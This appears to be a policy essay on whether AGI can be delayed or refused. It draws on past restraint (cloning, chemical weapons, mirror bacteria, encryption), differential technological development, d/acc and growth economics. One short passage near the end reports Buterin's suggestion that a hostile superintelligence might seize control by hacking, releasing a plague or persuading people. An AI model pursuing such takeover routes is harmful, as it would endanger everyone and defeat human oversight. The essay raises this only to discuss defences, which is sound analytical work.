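Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, argues that this is a large concession. Water runs downhill, but much of it is in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The reply also compares AI to the end of the British Empire, which was probably inevitable, though anyone living through it had good reason to care how it happened. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes.

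Individual choices have already affected the timing of AI. Drago points out that Google published the research behind modern language models, though keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that estimate, but if it is roughly right, different choices could have given governments decades more to prepare.

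People's ability to coordinate can change too. Barnett and colleagues infer from past failures that future attempts will fail, which assumes that governments won't get better at making agreements and checking that others keep them. Governments may not improve in time for AGI, though.

Belief in determinism can also help make it true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that even if technology doesn't drive history, influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". For example, a government that is certain its rival will build AGI has a strong reason to build it first.

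### Technologies that people slowed

Several of the technologies listed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) were plainly valuable. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also mentions genetically modified food, fracking and human cloning. Sometimes progress was slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses.

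Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than most people think. But the strep A trials eventually resumed, and penicillin reached patients in the 1940s. These examples are good evidence that a valuable technology can be delayed by ten or thirty years, but not that it can be refused permanently.

### Human cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of governments have since banned using cloning to make a human baby, and the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone in almost 30 years. Grace notes that countries have also held back from altering human genes, with little explicit coordination. When a Chinese scientist edited the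 genes of embryos that became babies, a court in China sent him to prison.

People have given up little by not cloning humans. Infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, which are much safer than cloning. The Scottish team needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly, and the Chinese researchers who announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018 had transferred 79 embryos to get two live births. A government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait about 25 years for the clone to grow up and train, and the clone might not choose physics. Human cloning therefore disproves the idea that whatever becomes possible soon happens, but Barnett and colleagues are right that it is weak evidence about technologies with quick rewards.

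### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemical weapons offered quicker rewards, and at first governments failed to restrain their use. At a conference in The Hague in 1899, the main European powers agreed not to use shells that spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, and all the major armies on the Western Front were soon using gas. It killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War.

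A 1925 protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their manufacture. Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks in the Second World War, but none used gas on the battlefields of Europe, though Japan used it in China. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans making and owning the weapons, and 193 countries belong to it. Its inspectors visit chemical plants as well as military sites. By July 2023, its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

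The ban has sometimes failed badly. Iraq killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds with gas in the 1980s, and Syria kept using chlorine as a weapon after joining the convention in 2013. But between 1899 and 1997, governments went from a promise with a loophole to a treaty with inspectors, so their ability to coordinate did improve.

Most armies gave up little by forgoing poison gas, because it works poorly against soldiers with masks, it can blow back on the side that released it, and explosives are a good substitute. Destroying the old stocks did cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. The chemical industry lost little, because the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts how chemicals are used rather than banning every substance that could be harmful. A company can still make chlorine to treat drinking water, for example.

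The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them took effect in 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and lasted into the 1990s. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies, uses the Soviet programme as its best example of a government secretly doing something widely considered unethical. For more than fifteen years, this apparently successful ban failed to stop one of the two strongest countries from developing the weapons.

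Grace wonders whether governments gave up chemical and biological weapons only because the weapons aren't useful. That is probably a large part of the explanation. This explanation fits the determinists' fourth step, so these cases don't refute the determinists.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. They don't exist. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years. In December 2024, researchers warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and crops might be unable to stop an infection by mirror bacteria.

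Many of those best placed to create mirror life have turned against it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the scientists behind the warning had once worked towards mirror life, and several American funders have said they won't fund attempts to create it. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no research group known to be trying, though the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing.

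The United States Government (2026) issued a policy on 20 July that ends federal funding for several kinds of high-risk biology. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that the policy covers mirror life and that institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. As of September, no government had banned the research by law. The American policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

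Rules attached to funding don't bind anyone who doesn't need the funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, except for rules on a list of dangerous agents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation.

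In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want governments to act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might be impossible afterwards. They expect that people who doubt the danger, think they can control it or want a weapon may try to create one anyway. They advise the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. Huxiu reports that the July policy also bars federal funding for researchers in China, which makes this cooperation harder.

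Mirror bacteria are the closest precedent for AGI in that scientists and funders are refusing to develop them because of an argument about what they would do, before any disaster has happened. But this refusal has lasted only two years, and nobody yet knows how to build one. Scientists have also given up little, because chemists can still study individual mirror molecules, some of which may make longer-lasting drugs. Restraint would be much harder to maintain if companies ever expected large profits from a mirror bacterium within a year.

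### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments did most of the advanced work on it until the 1970s, and the United States controlled exports of strong encryption as it did exports of weapons. Barnett and colleagues cite the US government's attempts to keep that control in the 1990s as an example of failed restraint. They write that the government prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that let officials read users' messages, and that these efforts collapsed within five years.

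That account is broadly right, but "prosecuted" is too strong for the best-known case. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it into a computer. The Clipper Chip, announced in 1993, was defunct by 1996. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the remaining limits on encryption exports.

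While the controls lasted, American companies generally had to weaken the software they sold abroad. They often limited keys to 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1997, a student in California found one in three and a half hours by trying keys on a few hundred computers. This weakness gave foreign customers an obvious reason to buy from someone else. Many websites went on accepting the weak keys after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit this.

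The controls failed because anyone with a computer could copy the product, and because banks and online shops needed it. A trained AI model is also a file that people can copy, so a government that tried to recall one after its release would probably do no better. Training a model is different because it requires a great many chips, which can't be sent over the internet.

### Conditions for restraint

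Five conditions seem to make restraint more likely: good substitutes, visible harm, few possible producers, easy verification and a small private gain. They work partly by changing what a builder expects to gain and lose. Let *G* be the builder's gain compared with using the best substitute, *q* the chance of getting caught, *P* the penalty, and *H* the harm that the builder expects to suffer from the technology itself. A selfish builder goes ahead if

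*G* > *qP* + *H*.

Substitutes reduce *G*, verification raises *q*, and visible harm makes voters willing to support a large *P*. The number of producers matters separately, because a ban on something as dangerous as AGI might fail if even one of them goes ahead.

| | Good substitutes | Visible harm | Few producers | Easy to verify | Small private gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Yes | In animals | No | Partly | Yes |
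| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, so far |
| Encryption | No | No | No | No | No |
| AGI | Partly | Not yet | Yes, for now | Partly | No |

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since one of them, encryption, meets none of the conditions. But in every case where restraint has mostly held, there were good substitutes and builders had little to gain. AGI has only partial substitutes, and its builders have a lot to gain.

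How good the substitutes are depends on how much people can do with narrow AI and tools that assist workers. Barnett and colleagues think full automation will outcompete such tools in the long run, while Drago thinks they could stay competitive for a long time.

AGI has caused no visible harm yet, but an accident with a less capable system could change public opinion quickly. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, but adds that public reactions to accidents are hard to predict or steer.

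The factor that most favors refusing AGI is that few companies can currently afford to train the most advanced models, but cheaper training would let more companies do so. A small group can also change its mind quickly. For decades, climate scientists mostly avoided research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and according to AI Impacts the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold after two years.

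Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than they can verify what it is used for. AI Impacts points out that anyone can recognise a nuclear power station under construction, whereas a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

Private gain is the biggest obstacle to refusing AGI. People have sometimes given up enormous benefits. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that failing to run early trials in which doctors deliberately infected volunteers with COVID-19 cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. But most of the benefit of those trials would have gone to the public, not to the vaccine makers. The companies that build AGI expect to keep a large share of its value. They can also earn money from each model along the way, whereas Maas found restraint easier when a technology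 took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses before it was finished.

Suppose a company expects to gain $1 trillion from AGI and has a 50% chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed $2 trillion to deter it, which hardly any company could pay. Governments would need other penalties, such as prison, or would need to prevent the work by controlling chips.

Grace's argument is about *H*. If an AI would probably destroy the world when switched on, it would be worthless to its builder too, so nobody would have an economic reason to build it. She notes that no treaty is needed to stop people eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to. On this view, persuading builders that the danger is real could deter them more than any fine. But they would have to believe it, and a builder who put the risk at 5% might still go ahead.

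A ban on AGI might also have to work better than past successful bans, because a single powerful AI might endanger everyone. By contrast, the convention on chemical weapons is still worth having despite Syria's attacks, and AI Impacts notes that two nuclear power stations are perhaps only twice as dangerous as one.

Suppose that each producer has a 1% chance of breaking the ban in any year, independently of the others. With *n* producers, the ban survives for *T* years with probability 0.99^(*nT*). With five producers, it has an 86% chance of lasting three years, 61% of lasting ten and 22% of lasting thirty. With 50 producers, the chance of lasting even three years is only 22%. On these assumptions, permanent refusal is almost certain to fail, but a delay of several years is likely to succeed while there are few producers.

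## Can protective technologies be made to arrive before dangerous ones?

If people can delay a dangerous technology but can't refuse it permanently, what they invent in the meantime matters a great deal. Bostrom built a strategy on this idea in *Existential Risks* (2002) and named it differential technological development, which means trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

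Bostrom proposed it because he doubted that governments could enforce bans. He thought that if a technology has large commercial potential and doesn't need rare materials or large factories, someone will probably develop it, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban is sometimes enough. For example, the ozone layer can recover even if a few factories secretly keep making the chemicals that damage it. But Bostrom also worried about nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom. If such a machine could copy itself in the wild and destroy the biosphere, a single violation could be fatal. He therefore wanted defences in place before many countries or groups could build one. In biology, he wanted vaccines, drugs, protective gear and diagnostic tests early, and biological weapons as late as possible.

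Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly (*Notes on Differential Technological Development*, 2024). He compares bans to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also points out that a technology's commercial potential isn't fixed. For example, opponents of nuclear power made some kinds of reactor so expensive to develop that hardly anyone tried.

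Even if every important invention will arrive eventually, their order may not be fixed. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, notes that many technologies develop slowly and independently, and that some go undeveloped for a long time because nobody makes the effort. Engineers in the nineteenth century could probably have built the mechanical calculators that Charles Babbage designed, but nobody completed one until 1991. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, far fewer people in the Americas might have died of diseases that Europeans brought.

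### A five-year gap

A simple example shows how much the order can matter. A dangerous technology arrives five years before the defence against it, and in each of those years it has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe before the defence arrives is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

People can shorten the gap from either end:

| Change | Years without a defence | Chance of catastrophe |
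|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9.6% |
| Danger two years later | 3 | 5.9% |
| Defence three years earlier | 2 | 4.0% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

People in this example only have to delay the dangerous technology, not prevent it for ever. The two-year delay removes the last 4% of risk because they use the time to finish the defence. If they wasted it, the delay would be worth little, since the gap would start later but last just as long.

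The example unrealistically assumes that the defence works perfectly. If it only cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of catastrophe over the 50 years after the danger arrives is about 28%. Deploying this defence three years earlier lowers that to about 25%. A better defence that cut the risk to 0.1% a year would lower it to about 14%, even if it arrived no sooner. When a danger is permanent, a researcher may do more good by improving a defence than by making it arrive sooner.

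People also have to adopt a defence early enough for it to work. Sandberg's clearest case of good ordering is quantum-safe encryption. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use when he wrote, so cryptographers began designing replacements before one existed. The American standards agency published its first three standards for them in August 2024. But a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once the machine exists. To keep messages secret for 20 years, senders have to adopt the new encryption at least 20 years before the machine arrives. A defence invented only ten years ahead would come too late for messages sent in the decade before its invention.

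### Three kinds of protection

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divides protective technologies by how they reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology. Defensive technologies protect people from it without changing it. Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk.

For a coal-fired power station, the safety technology is equipment that captures its carbon dioxide, a sea wall is a defensive technology, and a solar farm is a substitute. The same division works in other fields:

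| | Fossil fuels | Engineered viruses | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Carbon capture | Weak points built into laboratory strains | Training AI to pursue the goals people intend |
| Defensive | Sea walls | Vaccines and clean indoor air | Software with fewer flaws |
| Substitute | Solar power | Ways to deliver genes without a virus | Narrow AI |

Each kind of protective technology can fail in a different way. Safety technologies depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the dangerous technology. Sandberg notes that the American armed forces resented the locks engineers had designed to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, took years to adopt them fully, and may have set the codes to all zeros. Substitutes can introduce new dangers. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which could poison the household if it leaked. Nielsen treats the switch to chlorofluorocarbons as a case of the market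 reducing risk. The switch did make refrigerators safer for households, but chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer.

Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies to delaying dangerous ones, partly because delay needs nearly everyone to agree, while acceleration needs only one willing funder. If any one of ten laboratories could release something dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 40% chance that at least one releases it. He calls this the unilateralist's curse. The same arithmetic favours protective technologies. If ten funders each have only a 20% chance of recognising a good project, there is an 89% chance that at least one pays for it. Researchers also tend to welcome new money and fight limits on their work.

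The dangerous technology is harder to influence. Sandbrink and colleagues warn, in a passage that *Thinking Out Loud* quotes, that delay may be difficult unless a single actor or a handful of coordinating actors leads the field. They also became more modest about the idea. In 2022 they called it a principle of responsible innovation, but in their December 2023 revision they called it one lens among others for finding policies. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), drops the name. In every version, they conclude that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing.

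### What d/acc adds

In late 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, added a political element to the idea. He called his version d/acc, a play on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, whose supporters want to speed up technology in general. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) spells out the name as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration".

Buterin adds a concern about who controls the defence. He thinks free societies do best where people can easily defend themselves, as the Swiss could in their mountains. Where attack is easier, people need a strong protector, who may end up ruling them permanently. The authorities can also be a source of danger. He notes that governments paid for virus research that may have started the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spread through the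 air.

He therefore favours protection that ordinary people can own and check. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, filters already clean the air in most buildings. Pocket testers detect the new virus from a single breath, and any modern clinic can make the vaccine from published instructions. At first, most people rely on the filtered air and do nothing else. The outbreak ends two months later because 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected.

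This rules out some of what Bostrom recommended. In 2002, he listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it would make regulations easier to enforce. Buterin accepts that centralised control appeals to people who fear the worst technologies, but he thinks it would put too much trust in whoever held it.

Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They agreed that half a century would be long enough to build all these defences, but thought AGI might be only three years away, so people also had to slow dangerous technologies. In the 2025 essay, he accepts this and proposes two measures.

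The first is legal liability for harm that AI causes. He would place it mainly on users, since they decide what the AI does, but also on the companies that develop or offer it. He would even hold owners of computers and laboratories liable if an AI hacked their equipment and used it in a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

His second measure, for use only if liability isn't enough, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt its own army. If better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a 90% cut would offset about two years of that progress, and a 99% cut about four.

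Buterin calls both measures temporary, because he expects laptops to match what supercomputers could do about five years earlier. But although he is the main advocate of building defences, he has also concluded that people may need the ability to stop most of the world's AI chips. His version of the strategy is therefore closer to a pause than its name suggests, at least if AGI is close.

### Can money redirect research?

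Protective technologies often need funding before anyone can profit from them. Economists use the term directed technical change for research that follows profit, and which taxes and subsidies can therefore redirect. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) worked out when a government that intervenes to redirect research can stop intervening.

In their model, scientists choose between improving clean technology and improving dirty technology. They earn more from a technology that has a larger market and more existing knowledge to build on. Scarcity works the other way, since buyers pay more for whatever is in short supply. If the two technologies are close substitutes, most buyers choose the cheaper one, and research flows to whichever is already ahead. Leaving aside differences in how hard the research is, the reward for clean research compared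 with dirty research is roughly

(*A*_clean ÷ *A*_dirty)^((1 − *α*)(*ε* − 1)).

Here *A* is the productivity of each technology and *α* is the share of machines in production, set at one-third. The elasticity of substitution, *ε*, measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. If *ε* is 3, the exponent is 4/3. When dirty technology is four times as productive as clean technology, research on it is about six times as profitable, so scientists keep improving it and its lead grows.

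A subsidy can reverse this. If it moves the scientists to clean technology and they improve it by 7% a year while dirty technology stands still, clean technology catches up in about 20 years. The government can then end the subsidy because clean research has become more profitable. Once clean technology is twice as productive as dirty technology, research on it pays about two and a half times as much. A pollution tax also encourages clean research by shrinking the market for dirty technology. The best policy in the model uses both, since a tax alone would have to be needlessly high to redirect research.

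A temporary push is enough only if clean and dirty goods are close substitutes. With *α* at one-third, *ε* has to be at least 1.5, and the environment must still be in reasonable condition when the push begins. If *ε* is between 1 and 1.5, clean research can still take the lead, but growth in the rest of the economy keeps raising the demand for dirty goods, so the government has to intervene permanently. If *ε* is below 1, people need the two kinds of goods together, and only an end to long-run growth prevents disaster.

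Solar power is the best real-world test. Panels cost more than $100 a watt in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents by 2019, after adjusting for inflation. Sandberg cites Swanson's law, a rule that the price falls 20% each time the total number of panels ever shipped doubles. A tenfold fall in price therefore takes about ten doublings, which is about 31 years if the total doubles every three years. If subsidies make it double every two years, the same fall takes about 21 years.

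Governments did pay for those doublings. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and a German law of 2000 guaranteed the owners of new panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Chinese manufacturers then built enormous factories to meet the demand. Germany later cut its guaranteed prices sharply, but the world kept installing more panels, as the model predicts for a close substitute. Subsidies deserve only part of the credit, because the solar industry also learned from chipmakers and for years made panels from their leftover silicon.

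Cheap solar panels have not yet removed the danger of climate change. Solar farms produce nothing at night, so without batteries they are an imperfect substitute for coal, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024. Even a substitute that arrives late still prevents some of the harm from climate change. But if a technology could kill everyone in its first year, a substitute that took 40 years to become cheap would be useless unless somebody had started on it 40 years earlier.

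The result about temporary pushes also applies only to substitutes, such as solar power for coal. Defences don't reduce demand for the dangerous technology, just as buying antivirus software doesn't reduce a household's need for computers, so they may need public money for as long as the danger lasts.

Sometimes people buy enough protection for themselves. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and several soon crashed. Manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. Nielsen thinks markets supply safety well in such cases but badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or borne by someone else. Few people would pay much extra for a product because it slightly lowers the chance of human extinction.

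### Which technologies are protective?

Anyone who funds protective technologies has to decide which technologies are protective. Nielsen found that well-informed people often think the answer is obvious but disagree about what it is. Some told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they could help people keep up with superintelligence. Others thought they were obviously offensive, because a company or government could use them to control people.

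Several of Nielsen's other examples come from war. Nuclear missiles that can be launched after a nuclear attack could destroy another country, but they may also deter anyone from attacking. A defensive missile shield may make a country feel safe enough to strike first. Even a vaccine could help an aggressor release a disease that its own soldiers would survive, though Nielsen still counts vaccines as protective overall.

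Superintelligence is the most awkward example. In 2002, Bostrom listed it among the technologies especially worth promoting, arguing that people would have to face its dangers anyway and that it could help them against other risks, for example by shortening the period between the first dangerous nanotechnology and a working defence. Nielsen objects that it would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Discussing Bostrom's passage in *Asterisk*, Collier calls it "kind of wild to read now", and Crawford takes it as a sign of how hard the future is to predict.

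Governments have made similar mistakes when they had much more at stake. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. According to Sandberg, American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber. But Sandberg thinks people can judge a technology more reliably when its danger follows from its defining feature, as with a virus that researchers have deliberately made more contagious, or when the technology improves gradually.

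Even when everyone agrees on the aim, research on a defence can spill over and advance the danger. In the earlier example, a project that brings the defence forward three years cuts the risk from 9.6% to 4.0%. If its published results also bring the danger forward one year, the risk falls only to 5.9%. If they bring it forward four years, the gap between the danger and the defence grows to six years and the risk rises to 11.4%. Nielsen thinks some AI safety research has plausibly had this effect. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and the company can spend the extra income on a more powerful model.

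A funder can reduce this problem by choosing defences that reveal little that an attacker could use. An air filter works against thousands of germs without showing anyone how to make them. But developing a vaccine for a virus that doesn't yet exist may require someone to work out what that virus would look like. Nielsen recommends that independent people from varied backgrounds regularly check whether a line of research still reduces risk.

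### Crawford's complaint

Crawford told Collier that he hears far more people recommend differential development in the abstract than work out what to do in a specific field. For this reason, he worries that the wish to steer technology turns into calls to slow it down. Bostrom's strategy was both to slow dangerous technologies and to speed up protective ones, and he had less confidence in the slowing. A campaigner who can name the dangerous technology but none of the protective ones has only that part of the strategy.

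Collier answered by citing the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who tries to make biotechnology safer. Very little of that work is regulation, and his projects include secure screening for machines that make DNA, observatories to monitor wastewater for viruses, and germicidal light. Crawford already wanted all three. Collier recalled telling friends that the progress community might pay for a study of germicidal light because colds and flu keep so many people off work. Crawford posted the same argument online two days later.

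They had in mind far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres. It kills germs in the air, but the dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eyes absorb most of it, so lamps could stay on while people are in the room. In a 2022 experiment, British and American researchers used it to cut live bacteria in the air of a room-sized chamber by about 98%.

Results from ordinary buildings are less impressive so far. In a randomised trial published in 2025, researchers in South Australia tested germicidal ultraviolet lamps in four care homes. They found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on their main measure, though a secondary analysis showed about 12% fewer. The lamps were in shared areas, so residents could still infect each other elsewhere. Lamps in a few rooms may therefore do little against a pandemic, and the case for them depends on installing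 them in a large share of the places where people breathe the same air.

Wastewater monitoring has produced more encouraging results. In January 2025, researchers found measles virus in Houston sewage collected ten days before the city confirmed two cases. Most programmes test only for known diseases, but Esvelt's observatories read all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything spreading rapidly, which could reveal an unknown virus. If infections double every week, a system ten times as sensitive gives warning about 23 days sooner. Monitoring needs steady funding even in years when it finds nothing, but doesn't always get it. The White House's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the main American programme from about $125 million a year to about $25 million.

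DNA screening shows how careful design can limit dual use. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous sequences, but the list would be useful to an attacker. SecureDNA, a free service that Esvelt helped create, encrypts both the list and customers' orders so that neither side can read the other's.

Secure software is the most relevant of these defences to AI itself. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software, with a first prize of $4 million. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Attackers can use the same methods to find flaws, so this technology protects only people who install the repairs before someone breaks in.

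Safer programming languages have less of this problem because they prevent whole classes of flaw. Google wrote much of the new code for its Android phone system in such languages. The share of Android's security flaws caused by memory errors, which attackers often use to break into computers, fell from 76% in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. Attackers can learn almost nothing from this change that would help them against other systems.

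Funding for defensive technologies remains scattered. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, used its interview with Buterin to advertise a programme for founders of defensive companies at the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. But Owocki (2026), a d/acc supporter, argues in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that d/acc still lacks a map of useful projects, a way to vet them and enough capital. Buterin wants new ways to fund public goods, because inventors make little money from something anyone may copy, such as an open vaccine recipe.

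All these programmes can go ahead without AGI, and most would be worth having even if AGI never came. They are much less certain to protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence. Buterin suggests that an AI might take over the world by hacking computers, releasing a plague or persuading people to trust it, and he gives a defence against each. But a superintelligence might find another way that nobody has thought to defend against.

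## How much growth is possible without AGI?

Air filters, wastewater monitoring and safer software cost money, and rich countries can buy more of them than poor ones can. Anyone who wants these defences, as well as new medicines and cheap energy, needs to know how fast an economy could grow without AGI.

In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Barnett argues that growth would be far slower without AGI. His comparison of pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880 depends on his forecast that AGI will raise growth rates tenfold and then drive most innovation.

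### What electricity did to growth

Electricity shows that a single technology can become necessary for most others, but not that one can multiply growth. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu on the economics of AI, Clancy pointed out that American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century. It is hard to tell from a chart of that growth when electricity or computers arrived.

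Suppose AGI raised growth from 2% a year to 20%. AGI would then supply nine-tenths of all growth, much as Barnett predicts. A country that refused AGI would still grow at 2% a year, the rate that made rich countries rich, but it would lose that growth too if it halted technological progress altogether.

The 2% growth rate may not last, though. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites an estimate that American research becomes half as productive every 13 years. To keep growth steady, the country therefore has to double its research effort in that time, which means increasing it by about 5.5% a year. No rich country's population grows nearly that fast, so researchers may need AI just to maintain ordinary growth, but it doesn't have to be AGI.

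Electricity also took a long time to matter. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Americans would have lost little by the end of the century from a ten-year pause in 1880, though it might have delayed the larger gains that came later. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) suggests that AI may follow the same slow pattern.

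### Workers that can be copied

Barnett's tenfold figure comes from a theory of growth that Besiroglu explains in the debate with Clancy. People produce things with capital (such as machines and buildings), labour and ideas. Doubling the capital and labour should double output even without new ideas, because people can build and staff a second copy of every factory. But the extra workers also have new ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output more than doubles.

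For most of history, a larger population produced more ideas, which produced more food, which supported a larger population. Besiroglu thinks this loop explains why growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution. The loop's speed is limited because human populations never grow by more than a few per cent a year. A company that wanted more AI workers could buy more chips without waiting for the population to grow.

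Suppose AI and robots can do every job, and $100 of equipment produces $50 of goods a year. If the owners reinvest half of that and 5% of the equipment wears out each year, the stock of equipment grows at a rate of

*g* = *sA* − *δ* = 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 20% a year.

Here *s* is the share of output reinvested, *A* is the output from each dollar of equipment and *δ* is the rate of wear. Output grows at 20% too, even if nobody has a new idea. New ideas would raise *A* and speed up growth. In an economy that depends on human workers, this growth rate couldn't last, because each new machine would have fewer people to run it.

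The Foundation for American Innovation post objects that the result is fragile. If output grows with equipment raised to the power *α*, the example works only when *α* is exactly 1. If *α* is slightly lower, doubling equipment less than doubles output, and growth fades. According to the post, Besiroglu and his colleague Ege Erdil answer that research can make up for a lower *α*. They use an estimate that doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%, which adds 0.32 to the exponent. Growth then accelerates whenever *α* is above 0.68.

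The post argues that this estimate, which comes from human research, probably would not hold with billions of AI researchers. It compares them to guest workers in Qatar, whose extra labour is worth very little because employers can always hire more. It still predicts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but says it is hard to imagine growth staying at 30% a year for long.

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth at that rate. In the debate, Besiroglu used a lower threshold of about 20% a year for at least a decade. He gave this a 65% chance if AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%. Even Besiroglu and Erdil, who later founded Mechanize with Barnett, wrote in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that high confidence in explosive growth "seems currently unwarranted".

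### The work AI can't do

Clancy's doubts come mainly from bottlenecks. He compares invention to an assembly line whose workers can't help each other, so the slowest worker sets the pace. If AI does half the tasks instantly, the line moves no faster until the people who used to do those tasks retrain to help with the rest, and then it moves twice as fast.

Whole sectors can be bottlenecks in the same way. Suppose families spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on care that only people can provide, and always want the two in the same proportions. If AI cuts the labour needed for the goods by 90%, the same workforce can supply about 1.8 times as much of both, and families then spend 91% of their money on care. A 99% cut raises output to 1.98 times its original level, and even eliminating that labour entirely would only double the original output.

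If AI takes over a share *s* of all work and people must do the rest, output can rise to at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its original level. That is four times at 75% and ten times at 90%. Yearly growth depends on how quickly this happens. A tenfold rise over 20 years is about 12% a year, while the same rise over a century is 2.3% a year, roughly the twentieth-century rate.

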